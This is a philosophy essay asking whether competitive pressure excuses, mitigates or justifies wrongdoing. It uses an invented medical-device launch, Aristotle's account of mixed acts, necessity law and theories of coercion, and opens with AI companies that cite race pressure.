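# Moral Responsibility for Choices Made under Competitive Pressure

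## The claim that the race leaves no choice

Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing customers, money, staff or influence to rivals if one holds back and they do not. People who have done something regrettable often cite it in their defence. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, quote Dermot Gleeson, the former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who answered to the Irish parliament in 2015 for the bank's reckless lending to property developers before the 2008 crash. He said that if the bank had stopped, its rivals would have met its customers "with glee, the competition was so fierce". Philosophers and lawyers ask whether such a defence shows that the act was right, clears the person of blame, reduces the blame, or only explains what happened.

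The same defence now appears in the dispute over how fast to build advanced AI. In July, employees of the leading AI companies, 1,386 at the current count, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic, one of those companies, had loosened its safety commitments earlier that year, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) linked the change to the same rivalry.

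The employees wrote of pressure, which comes in degrees, and others have used stronger or weaker words. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the signatories as acknowledging that no lab "can afford" to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no one is "willing" to. The Associated Press' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) observed that in theory the leading companies could slow their models at any time. People say "no choice" of companies that cannot stop, cannot afford to, or do not want to, but these companies are in different moral positions.

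### An early launch

An invented case helps to distinguish the meanings of "no choice". Corran makes glucose monitors, which people with diabetes use at home to decide how much insulin to take. Its new model has six weeks of testing left when the directors learn that a rival, Vell, will start selling a competing monitor on Monday. Corran ships on the Friday before, without finishing the tests. They would have shown that the device reads too high in cold rooms, and over the winter some users take too much insulin and end up in hospital. When a journalist asks the directors why they did not wait, they say they had no choice.

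When the people who decided to launch say the race left them no choice, they may mean that they could not have done otherwise, in which case they deny that the launch was up to them. They may mean that waiting would have hurt Corran too much, in which case they admit that they chose to launch but ask to be blamed less or not at all. Or they may mean that waiting would have made things worse for everyone, including users, and then they are defending the launch itself.

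"Responsible" has several senses. Corran's directors are responsible for testing their products, meaning they have a duty to do so, and a faulty sensor is causally responsible for the bad readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates both of these from the sense at issue, which is whether a person has the right relation to an act for others to hold them accountable for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may not be to blame if they had no reason to expect it. A person is blameworthy when they are responsible for a wrong in a way that makes blame fitting.

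A person defending an act can therefore deny that it was wrong or dispute their responsibility for it. J. L. Austin illustrated both defences in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) with a person who drops a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, a reason that shows the act was not wrong in the circumstances. "There was a wasp" is an excuse, a reason not to blame someone for an act that was wrong. Mitigation is a reason to blame someone less without dropping the blame. Austin thought the word was unclear between partial justification and partial excuse. He also thought that few excuses clear anyone completely.

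An account of why someone acted can also be a mere explanation, which leaves the blame unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and superstitiously believes this will destroy them. Knowing this helps us understand his behaviour, but it doesn't make us think better of him.

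### "We could not have waited"

Taken literally, this claim would be a strong defence. Many philosophers have held that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* traces this principle back to Greek thought. Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969 and philosophers still disagree about it, but neither view helps Corran's directors. If a warehouse contractor had released the monitors without telling them, the launch would not have been up to them. But they met, discussed the date and voted, and they could have voted to wait.

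Axios and Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), both describe AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would do better if all held back. This description is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not even in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. But even if the description fits, a company can still choose an option that leaves it worse off. Silver and Garofalo add that a game-theoretic description of the firms' position does not explain why anyone in that position should escape blame. On its own, then, the prisoner's dilemma may explain why a company races but does not excuse it.

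Courts have also said that people had no choice when they could physically have acted otherwise. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), a Supreme Court of Canada case on the necessity defence, Chief Justice Dickson described a lost climber who breaks into a mountain cabin to escape freezing to death. The climber is physically able to stay outside, but Dickson held that his choice was no true choice because normal human instincts compelled it. Fehr (2023) explains in *The Moral Foundation of Criminal Defences and the Limits of Constitutional Law* that the court called such acts morally involuntary, meaning that they are physically voluntary but the person has no other viable or reasonable option.

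The word "reasonable" matters most there. The legal scholar Donald Galloway, in *Necessity as a Justification*, objected that people can and do resist their instincts, so an appeal to instinct cannot settle whether they are at fault. We let the climber off because we do not expect anyone to freeze to avoid damaging a cabin door. Galloway contrasts him with a person who blows up a city because someone has threatened to break his finger. Both act out of fear, but they differ in how much they stood to lose and how much harm they did to avoid losing it, so only the climber has a defence.

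### "Waiting would have cost us too much"

In everyday speech, people who say they had no choice usually mean that they had no reasonable alternative. Chevarie-Cossette (2021), in *Excuses and Alternatives*, imagines that he lives in London and has a class to teach in Oxford at one o'clock, but at midday no trains are running. He could hire a taxi for £200, but he takes the bus and arrives late. His students should accept that he had no choice, even though he could have taken the taxi. If he had been due to perform urgent surgery, the same excuse would fail, because £200 is a reasonable price when a patient is waiting. He calls an alternative "eligible" if its cost, moral or material, is not too high for someone reasonably to opt for it. So whether a person had an eligible alternative depends partly on what matters and how much, as well as on facts about the market.

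Corran is closer to the surgeon than to the lecturer, since a wrong reading can put a user in hospital, so its directors should have been ready to accept a heavy loss to avoid that risk. If waiting six weeks would have lost them 3 per cent of the year's sales, the loss explains the launch but does not reduce their blame. If it would have lost them a hospital contract that pays a third of the staff, most people would probably treat the loss as mitigation, and blame them less than if they had launched to collect a bonus. If waiting would have closed the company and put four hundred people out of work, one could argue for a full excuse, but even then it is not obvious, because nobody asked the users whether they would accept the risk that kept Corran in business.

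Silver and Garofalo adopt the view that we normally infer from a wrongful act that the person had ill will or too little regard for the people they wronged, and that an excuse blocks this inference. Someone who stirs poison into a friend's tea from a bag marked "sugar", which she had no part in labelling, has shown no ill will. Cost can also block the inference, but less easily than ignorance does. Corran's directors knew that the tests were unfinished, so they have to show that people who cared properly about the users might still have given way, and a cost of three per cent of sales is not enough to show that.

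The directors' beliefs matter as well. Chevarie-Cossette himself concludes that the lack of an eligible alternative is a good excuse only if we judge eligibility by what the agent knew or could reasonably believe. If a delay would have bankrupted Corran, but the directors expected it to cost almost nothing and shipped out of impatience, the threat of bankruptcy would hardly excuse them. Anyone who uses cost as an excuse therefore needs some record of what they believed at the time.

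Part of the cost to the AI companies is public. In September 2026, Martin pointed to Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and to the fall in AI stocks after their leaders called for a slowdown. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said safety concerns would delay his company's offering, which suggests it could bear at least some of that cost.

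Some philosophers doubt that having to make a heavy sacrifice should be classed as an excuse. On the classical view, a person who is fully excused has done wrong but is not at fault. Bruno, in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, argues that ignorance, duress and compulsion all bear directly on whether the act was permissible. If he is right, and waiting really would have required more of Corran than anyone could ask, then the launch may not have been wrong at all. The classification matters in practice because people also demand apologies, explanations and compensation from those who have done wrong, and an excuse that removes blame may not remove those demands.

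### "Waiting would have made things worse"

This is a claim of justification. Suppose 60,000 people will buy a new monitor this winter. Vell's device misleads 3 in every 1,000 users badly enough to put them in hospital, and Corran's misleads 1. If Corran waits, all 60,000 buy from Vell and 180 go to hospital. If Corran ships and takes half the market, 90 of Vell's users and 30 of Corran's go to hospital, a total of 120, which is 60 fewer than if it waits. On these figures, the directors were right to ship, so they have no wrong to excuse.

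Corran needed the last six weeks of testing to establish its own failure rate, so the directors' calculation relies on a number that they chose not to measure. It also assumes that everyone who cannot buy from Corran will buy from Vell, though some would have kept the monitor they already had. And it compares the launch only with doing nothing, but Corran could have told buyers that the tests were incomplete, or sold first to clinics that check the readings against a blood sample. If either course would have brought the total below 120, the launch as it happened was not justified.

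The law recognises this kind of reasoning warily. In *Perka*, Dickson thought it rightful for a Good Samaritan to commandeer a car and break the speed limit to get an accident victim to hospital. Yet, as Fehr recounts, he refused to let judges develop necessity as a general justification, for fear that it would become "the last resort of scoundrels". He worried that lawbreakers would weigh the law against their own values. There is some ground for the same worry when a company with sales at stake decides for itself whether its launch does more good than harm.

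Corran's directors also cannot combine this defence with the claim that they were unable to wait. Galloway found it bizarre that *Perka* required an act to be both the lesser evil and the only realistic option. He considered a climber who breaks into the cabin to save somebody else. We want to praise that climber, and praise makes sense only if the climber could have done otherwise. Similarly, directors who call the launch the responsible decision want credit for choosing it, but they deny that they had a choice if they also call it unavoidable.

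### A race and a gunman

Discussions of pressure often start from a gunman who demands a wallet, but Corran's situation differs from that of the gunman's victim in several ways. Vell gave no order and may not have known that Corran's tests were unfinished. The victim has seconds to decide, whereas Corran stood to lose customers over months. Silver and Garofalo distinguish market competition from duress because duress is a response to an immediate threat, while the market creates a general insecurity. Corran also put pressure on Vell, whose directors now have a reason to cut short the tests on their next model.

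Researchers have found this mutual pressure in an experiment and in an economic model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of firms racing towards human-level AI. In some circumstances these firms keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be worse than having no such AI, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, whereas a gunman's victim has no comparable power over the gunman.

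## Aristotle on acts done under pressure

Corran's directors could have voted to wait, yet most people would feel that the market had some part in their vote. Aristotle discussed acts of this kind in the fourth century BC, at the start of Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and pardon or even pity them for what they do involuntarily, so anyone who studies virtue or writes laws has to tell the two apart. He found two things that make an act involuntary, force and ignorance. The directors knew that the tests were unfinished, so only force could make their vote involuntary.

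### Carried by the wind

Aristotle counts an act as forced only when its source lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it. His examples are someone carried off by the wind and someone in the power of other men.

Philosophers have found even this definition hard to apply. Yi (2024), in *Compulsion, Ignorance, and Involuntary Action*, objects that a person whom the wind carries off is not acting at all, so it makes little sense to speak of a forced act. John Cooper suggested instead the example of a sailor who steers for one harbour while the wind blows him into another. The sailor does act, but Yi replies that it is the wind that brings him to the wrong harbour. Hall, in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, doubts that anyone contributes nothing. A man whom two others carry away can fight them, go limp or hang on to them, and what he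 does affects how they carry him.

Hall's point applies to companies that describe themselves as swept along by a race. A company cannot stop its rivals from moving, but it can resist, go along with them or help set the pace. Corran's directors voted to go along, so they were not forced in Aristotle's strict sense.

### The tyrant and the storm

Aristotle then turns to two harder cases. In one, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless he obeys an order to do something shameful. In the other, a captain throws cargo overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls these acts mixed but says they are more like voluntary acts than involuntary ones.

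Aristotle calls acts such as throwing cargo overboard in a storm "mixed" because nobody would choose them for their own sake. No sensible captain would throw good oil into the sea in calm weather. But in the storm the captain moves his own arms, and Aristotle holds that when a movement begins in a person, it is in that person's power to make it or not. He also insists that "voluntary" and "involuntary" apply to the moment of action, because people always act on particular occasions. On this occasion, given what he stood to lose, the captain chose to throw the oil.

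The man must also be acting against his wishes. Yi points out that if he had wanted to do the shameful thing anyway, Aristotle would not count it as a mixed act, even though the tyrant threatened him.

Di Nucci, in *Aristotle and Double Effect*, compares these cases with the later doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows people to cause a harm that they foresee but do not intend, but does not allow them to cause the same harm as a means to their end. He concludes that the doctrine cannot justify the captain's act, because the captain saves the ship by getting rid of the cargo. Corran's directors are better placed in this respect, since the launch did not depend on anyone going to hospital. But the doctrine also requires a proportionately serious reason for allowing the harm, so the directors would still have to show that what they stood to lose was serious enough.

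### Four verdicts

An act that is more or less voluntary is open to praise and blame, and Aristotle gives four verdicts on acts done under pressure. If a tyrant threatens to kill a father's children unless he kneels in the market square and calls himself a coward, we praise him for kneeling, because he endures something shameful for a great and noble end. If he does the same for a dinner invitation, Aristotle blames him, since he thinks only an inferior person endures great indignity for something trifling. If he reveals a friend's hiding place under torture, he has done what he ought not to do, but we pardon him without praising him because the pressure "overstrains human nature". Finally, Aristotle thinks we should refuse some acts, such as killing our mother on a tyrant's orders, even if it means dying after terrible suffering.

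Aristotle's example of such an act comes from a play by Euripides that survives only in fragments, in which Alcmaeon kills his mother. According to a note in *Book 3*, a modern translation, Alcmaeon's father had threatened to curse him unless he killed her. Aristotle finds it absurd to say that this threat forced him.

Aristotle offers no formula for deciding what is worth enduring for what, because the cases differ too much. He adds that sticking to the decision is harder still, since what threatens us is usually painful and what we are pressed to do is shameful. Still, some business cases are fairly easy to judge. Directors who ship an untested monitor to protect 3 per cent of the year's sales resemble the man who kneels for a dinner invitation, but they endanger their customers rather than just humiliating themselves.

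Pardon is closest to what people ask for when they plead competition. Scholars often translate Aristotle's word for it, *sungnōmē*, as forgiveness or sympathy. Phillips-Garrett (2017), in *Sungnōmē in Aristotle*, argues that it means something closer to an excuse, which a judge grants because blame would be unfair and need not feel sorry for anyone to grant. She finds a further condition in a later book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that people overcome by strong pleasures or pains deserve pardon if they struggled against them. Directors could say they had struggled if they had asked the hospital for more time and offered it a discount to wait, but not if they had approved the launch in a ten-minute meeting.

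Scholars disagree about why, for Aristotle, someone who does wrong under torture deserves pardon. Echeñique (2023), in *Aristotle on Compulsive Affections and the Natural Capacity to Withstand*, argues that Aristotle counted feelings too strong for human nature to withstand as compulsion. Reed (2021), in *Overstraining Human Nature in the Nicomachean Ethics*, thinks that in at least some of these cases the person does wrong voluntarily, and that a rare person could have done the right act instead. On either view the pressure has to be extreme. The loss of a contract hardly qualifies, since companies regularly lose contracts without shipping untested medical devices. Most modern theories of duress require only that we could not fairly expect the person to resist.

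### Profit and mission

Aristotle also rejects the claim that pleasant or noble things compel us because they draw us from outside. He replies that every act would then be compulsory, since people do everything for the sake of one or the other. He adds that people who act under compulsion do so with pain, while those who pursue something pleasant or noble do so with pleasure. He considers it absurd to blame the attraction instead of ourselves for being so easily caught, or to take credit for our fine acts while blaming pleasant things for our shameful ones.

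In business the pleasant thing is usually profit and the noble thing is often a mission. One of Corran's directors might say that the market forced the company to take the available sales, and another that people with diabetes needed a better monitor too urgently for the company to delay. But a bakery that opens at dawn also acts for profit, and nobody thinks it has no choice. The point about credit also applies, so if the directors would have credited their own foresight for a successful launch, they cannot blame the market for a harmful one.

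A noble aim still matters, because it is why we praise the father who kneels for his children. Similarly, a company's mission may help justify an early launch if the launch really served the mission and the harm was small compared with the benefit, but the mission cannot show that the company was unable to wait.

Fear is harder to dismiss than attraction, because Aristotle's mixed acts include things people do from fear of a greater evil. But a company can describe almost any gain it hopes for as a loss it fears, since the customers it does not win will go to a rival. A director who says "we were afraid of losing the winter market" may have feared that staff would lose their jobs or that a bonus would be lost.

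### The *Eudemian Ethics*

In the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main work on the subject, Aristotle stays closer to how people under threat describe themselves. Those who do something bad to avoid flogging, prison or execution say that they acted from necessity. Aristotle first suggests that perhaps they all act willingly, since they could have accepted the punishment. He then considers dividing the cases by whether the circumstances depended on the person. If they did, he acts willingly, even if he does not wish to do the deed. If they did not, he acts under compulsion "in a sense", because he chooses what he is trying to secure and not the deed itself.

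Aristotle also makes compulsion a matter of degree. People act under more compulsion when avoiding violent pain than when avoiding mild pain, and when avoiding pain than when seeking enjoyment. To plead compulsion, they must be avoiding an evil worse than what they do. He says it would be ridiculous for a man to kill someone who was groping to catch him, apparently in a game like blind man's buff, and then plead necessity. On this account, fear of closing would give Corran's directors a better plea than hope of a larger market share.

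*Aristotle's discussions of involuntary actions in the ethics* (2012) attributes the differences between the *Eudemian Ethics* and the *Nicomachean Ethics* to the method Aristotle follows in each. These differences can change the verdict on someone who helped to create the pressure. Suppose Corran's directors had promised the hospital a delivery date that their engineers called impossible. Judged only by the moment of the launch, they are in the same position as directors surprised by a rival. The *Eudemian Ethics* treats them differently because the circumstances depended on them. The *Nicomachean Ethics* reaches a similar result later, using the example of a man who cannot call back a stone he has thrown but could have chosen not to throw it.

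Aristotle writes in the *Eudemian Ethics* that what is up to a man depends on what "his nature is able to bear". If he means the individual's own nature, an unusually timid director might have an excuse that a braver one would lack. Phillips-Garrett takes him to mean the limits of human beings in general, which would agree with the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where pardon depends on the pressure being more than anyone could withstand.

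### A wrong with an excuse, or a right act with a cost

Scholars also disagree about whether a mixed act can be both right and shameful. Michael Stocker thinks it can, and that Aristotle thought so too. His *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life* (1989) defends the idea of "dirty hands", the philosophers' term for acts that are justified, or even obligatory, and still morally wrong. He says the bad in such an act counts first when the person decides what to do, where better reasons override it, and again afterwards, as something to regret or feel ashamed of.

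According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Michael Walzer argued that until about the end of 1941 the threat of a Nazi victory was so grave that Britain was required to bomb German cities, although killing thousands of civilians was gravely immoral. Once the emergency had passed, he thought, the bombing was simply immoral. Many philosophers object that no act can be both required and wrong. *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (de Wijze 2022) defends the idea against this charge of incoherence.

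In *Dirtying Aristotle's Hands?* (2007), Karen Nielsen denies that, for Aristotle, an act can be voluntary, right all things considered and still shameful or wrong in the same circumstances. Her argument relies partly on his remarks about shame elsewhere in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and in the *Rhetoric*. She does not think he uses "mixed" to name a separate class of acts, and Yi reports that she treats it as a provisional label.

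Aristotle's wording gives some support to each side. He says that any sensible man would throw the cargo overboard, which suggests that nothing about the act is wrong. But he also says that we praise people who endure "something base" for a noble end, which suggests that what they endure remains base. Nielsen's reading seems better, because Aristotle has already said that a mixed act is involuntary in the abstract but voluntary on the occasion. An act can likewise be base in the abstract, because it would usually be shameful, without being shameful on the occasion.

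On her reading, some acts done under pressure are still wrong. Aristotle says that the person he pardons did "what he ought not", so that person acted wrongly but has an excuse, whereas the captain acted rightly despite the loss. People who plead competition often confuse the two cases, and ask for the approval given to the captain when the most they could hope for is the pardon given to the tortured man.

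### Whose cargo it is

The storm is an easy case partly because, if the captain owns the cargo, nobody else has reason to complain when he throws it overboard. Translations differ on whose cargo it is. In W. D. Ross's, the captain throws away "goods", while in F. H. Peters's, which Standard Ebooks' *Book III* reprints, nobody would ordinarily throw away "his property".

Suppose instead that the oil belongs to Philon, a merchant asleep below. The captain is still right to throw it overboard. Philon would otherwise drown with everyone else, and Di Nucci notes that in Aristotle's example the cargo would presumably be lost in the shipwreck anyway. So Philon is no worse off than if the captain had done nothing, but he loses something that the other merchants keep. If the captain chose the oil because the heavier marble beside it belonged to his brother-in-law, Philon has a real complaint, even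 though somebody's cargo had to go.

Suppose the heaviest thing on deck is a small boat, the passengers' only way off if the ship goes down. If the ship will sink within minutes unless the captain lightens it, he may throw the boat over, because he is exposing the passengers to one danger to save them from a worse one. But if the ship is sound and the storm will only make him late for market, throwing the boat over trades their safety for a better price.

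Unlike the people on the captain's ship, Corran's customers did not share the danger. If the company had closed, they would have kept the monitors they had or bought Vell's. The captain's defence does not cover directors who weaken a safety test to save their company, because they expose people outside the danger to a risk for the sake of those inside it.

If Vell's monitor were the more harmful of the two, as in the earlier figures, the customers would share the danger. Even then, the comparison with the cargo is not exact, because Philon's oil is lost whatever the captain does, while some of the people hospitalized because of Corran's monitor might have stayed well with Vell's.

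### What the others owe Philon

Roman law has an answer to Philon's complaint. If the master throws cargo overboard to lighten a ship, and the ship is saved, everyone whose property survived shares the loss. Roman lawyers adopted this rule, which they traced to the sea law of Rhodes, and the emperor Justinian's *Digest* preserves it. Maritime law still applies the principle under the name of general average.

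Suppose the ship is worth 400 silver coins, Philon's oil 200, a second merchant's wine 300 and a third merchant's marble 100. The oil the master threw away was a fifth of the total value, so each owner bears a fifth of what they had at stake. The shipowner pays 80, the wine merchant 60 and the marble merchant 20. Philon receives these 160 coins and bears the remaining 40 himself.

They all pay because Philon's loss saved their property, not because they did wrong. The master was right to throw the oil overboard, and the merchants did nothing. If the ship sank despite the jettison, merchants who recovered goods from the wreck owed Philon nothing. Since the debt depends on who benefited rather than on fault, a justified act can create one.

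Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what is still owed after a justified or excused act, such as regret, an explanation or repair. Even if Corran's launch was justified, the users who took too much insulin on cold mornings bore a loss so that the company could stay open and its staff could keep their jobs. By the reasoning of the Rhodian law, Corran should pay their costs without waiting for a court to find it at fault. It should also tell them what went wrong and what the directors knew when they decided. A company that refuses to pay because it "had no choice" misunderstands its defence, since the captain had a far stronger one and Philon was still owed his 160 coins.

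The Roman jurists held that nobody could put a price on the body of a free person, so they left passengers' lives out of the calculation. The rule can compensate for lost oil but not for a drowned passenger.

The remainder left by a right choice can be a feeling. Gillard (2018), in *Aristotle on Virtuous Disharmony*, discusses Karen Stohr's example of an employer who must lay off half her loyal staff in a global downturn to save the business. In the example, she does the right thing, yet she cannot eat that morning, finds the conversations extremely hard, and afterwards worries about whether the people she laid off will find work and pay their mortgages. Many modern followers of Aristotle hold that a virtuous person takes pleasure in acting well, but Gillard argues that in mixed acts a good person may well feel torn, because she is acting against dispositions that are usually right.

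Philosophers who write about dirty hands disagree about which feeling is fitting. Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* lists guilt, regret, anguish and remorse among their answers. If Nielsen is right about Aristotle, the employer has reason for sorrow but not for guilt. Whether or not guilt is fitting, her former staff have a claim on her, because others kept their jobs partly as a result of their dismissal. She owes them as much severance pay as the business can afford, an honest account of why she chose them, and the first offer of work when she hires again.

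## Whether market competition coerces anyone

Aristotle discussed the tyrant and the storm together, but we can blame the tyrant for the father's shameful act, while nobody can blame a storm. People who cite competition as an excuse often say that a rival forced them to act, as though the rival were a tyrant.

In everyday speech, "coercion" can mean almost any pressure, from advertising to the need to earn a living. Philosophers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Kiener writes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that almost all theorists also assume that only a person or a group can coerce, not mere circumstances. On that assumption, the storm does not coerce the captain. Competition is harder to classify because it consists of things that people do.

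### Threats and baselines

Modern discussion of coercion largely goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his six conditions. Suppose a robber tells a cashier that he will shoot her if she keeps the till shut. He wants to stop her from keeping it shut, he makes a claim to her, and the claim is that he will make keeping it shut much worse for her. She believes him, she opens the till, and she does so partly to avoid being shot. All six conditions hold, so on Nozick's account he has coerced her.

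Vell meets hardly any of these conditions. It gave Corran no order, and its directors would presumably have been glad if Corran had waited. A threat is also conditional. The robber says he will shoot only if the cashier refuses, but Vell was going to launch on Monday whatever Corran did.

Some market pressure does come with a condition. The hospital might tell Corran to deliver by Friday or lose the contract to Vell, which has the same form as the robber's demand. Ordinary offers also have this form, such as a salesman's promise of a holiday to anyone who pays for it. Philosophers distinguish threats from offers using a baseline, which is how things would otherwise stand for the person. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline. A customer who turns the salesman down gets no free holiday, but people don't normally get free holidays, so the salesman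 has only made an offer.

Nozick saw that "normally" is ambiguous. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him. Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baselines. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave would be the moral one.

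Nozick's rule gives strange results in business. Suppose Corran has sold the only monitor on the market for five winters, and Vell offers to stay out for a sixth in return for £2 million. Corran's directors would prefer to measure their position against the last five winters, and by that baseline Vell is threatening them. The rule would therefore let any established company treat such a proposal from a newcomer as a threat. But Corran has no right to be the only seller, so by the moral baseline Vell's arrival would leave it no worse off than it ought to be. The customers, not Corran, have a complaint about the £2 million, because they would pay for it in higher prices.

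### The two pharmacists

The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) became the standard work, relied on the moral baseline. He argued that a threat is coercive only if it is wrongful and leaves the person no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat is wrongful if it would make the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, shows why the first test matters. Someone urgently needs a medicine, and a private pharmacist sells it to him for $50, a fair price. In a second version, the pharmacist works for a public service that gives the medicine away, but she demands $50 for herself before she will hand it over. In both versions the patient has little choice but to pay the $50. Yet only the corrupt pharmacist coerces him, because he has a right to free medicine only in the second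 version.

A rival who merely competes resembles the private pharmacist. Even if losing the winter market would have closed Corran, leaving its directors no reasonable choice but to ship, Vell did nothing wrong by selling a monitor to people who wanted one, since Corran had no right to their custom. The hospital would also be within its rights to take its business elsewhere. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, sees nothing objectionable in a similar case, where a car buyer threatens to go to another dealer unless this one adds an extended warranty.

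Wertheimer's approach is weak because it assumes an answer to the question of who has a right to what, and critics of the market dispute that answer. If the rules of property and trade are themselves unjust, the fact that everyone has followed them does little to show that no one was coerced.

### Marx on the mill-owners

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), made the best-known case that competition coerces. His chapter on the working day describes English employers who worked people, including children, for so long that many died young. Employers gained by every extra minute, and one told a factory inspector that ten minutes of overtime a day would put a thousand a year in his pocket. An employer who shortened the day alone would therefore give up money that his rivals went on making, and risk losing trade to them. For this reason, some Staffordshire pottery owners asked for a law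 to limit children's hours. Marx thought that the outcome does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist", and that competition imposes "external coercive laws" on each of them.

Marx had some evidence that restraint costs money. When the price of cotton rose, manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to shorten their hours for a fixed period, which ended in late 1871. The wealthier firms used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

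Marx may well be right about employers as a group, but it does not follow that competition coerced any one of them. Long hours can become universal because the owners who refuse them go out of business. That would explain why nearly every surviving mill worked long hours, without showing that any particular owner had to. When Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified", he is describing a role. He imagines a worker telling his employer that the employer may be a model citizen, though the thing he represents has no heart. The person in that role can sell the mill, or campaign for a shorter day as the small owners of Blackburn did.

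The chapter also quotes factory inspectors on owners who broke the legal limits. These owners calculated their chance of getting away with it, and saw that the fines were small enough to leave them a profit even if they were caught. The inspectors called this a temptation too great for many to resist. Aristotle would not have counted such a temptation as compulsion, and it is certainly not a threat.

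### Hale and the kidney

The American legal theorist Robert Hale found a better candidate for the coercer in the state. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) opposed those who thought government should leave the economy alone. *Are Markets Coercive?*, a blog post by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, lays out the argument. To own something is to have a right to exclude others from it, and the state backs that right with the threat of force. Excluding people restricts what they can do. Property therefore involves coercion everywhere, and so do the markets that depend on it.

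Unlike Marx's argument, Hale's identifies a threat that comes from people. If Corran closed, an engineer who lost her job could not just take food from a shop or move into an empty flat, because the police would stop her. Her fear of unemployment is partly a fear of what other people would do to her. The directors might say that this fear, shared by four hundred staff, made them ship.

Zwolinski objects that Hale's reasoning also applies to bodies. The law stops people from taking one another's kidneys, so by that reasoning a man who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it, and hardly anyone would accept that. A follower of Hale could reply that the law does restrict the patient, and that we accept the restriction because control over our own bodies matters so much. But then we are judging the restriction by how much it matters, not by whether it is coercive.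 Zwolinski's complaint is that if the word "coercive" applies everywhere, we cannot use it to pick out the arrangements worth criticising.

He is equally dissatisfied with the libertarian reply that voluntary exchange cannot be coercive by definition, which will persuade only people who already accept the libertarian view of rights. In a 2026 paper in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, he grants that markets coerce and asks how much it matters. The answer depends on what alternatives people keep, how widely power is spread, and whether the coercion threatens a vital interest, meaning one so basic that morality cannot fairly demand its sacrifice. The coercion is serious in a company town, where one firm employs everybody and often owns the houses, but usually not in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

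On this view, competition, which Corran's directors blame, helps make a market less coercive. The engineer is better off if Vell is hiring, and people with diabetes are better off if they can buy from either company. But such grading is of limited use in assigning blame, because it measures how bad an arrangement is for the people who live under it, not what they may do to others as a result. A miner in a company town is under severe pressure, but he still may not sell his neighbours medicine he has not tested.

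### Other names for the pressure

Garnett offers a more sympathetic reading of people who say that the market coerces them. In one of his examples, a woman tells her partner, who cannot imagine life without her, that she will leave him unless he cuts his ties with his religious community. She has every right to leave, but many people would still say that she coerces him. Garnett thinks they are pointing to something bad in the man's life, which is that he is subject to someone else's will. He treats this as separate from the coercion that makes an act wrong or excuses the victim. A small supplier might be subject to a large customer in the same way if the customer dictates its prices, hours and staffing, but Vell was not trying to run Corran.

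Markets can also be criticised without claiming that anyone coerces anyone else. *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025) reports the philosopher Waheed Hussain's argument that markets draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgment. This fits a winter in which two companies cut their testing short although neither board thinks that wise. The argument is a good reason to change the rules under which the companies compete, but a weaker defence for Corran's directors, since they did use their judgment.

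### Rivals who cheat

Vell has so far competed fairly, and the case for coercion looks stronger against a rival who does not. In 1983 the bioethicist Thomas Murray argued that athletes who take drugs put coercive pressure on those who would rather not. Suppose a runner, Ines, has trained for ten years, and several of her rivals start taking a drug that improves their times by two per cent, which is more than the gap between first place and tenth. If she stays clean she will lose, so to keep running at this level she has to take the drug too. Ines has a right to race against people who follow the rules, so by breaking them her rivals have left her worse off than she ought to be.

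But the runners who take drugs have not proposed anything to Ines. Each of them hopes that the others will stay clean, because his advantage disappears once everybody takes drugs. He is not trying to make Ines take the drug, and she could not make him stop by taking it. He has seriously wronged her by cheating her out of a place in the final, but he has not made her take the drug.

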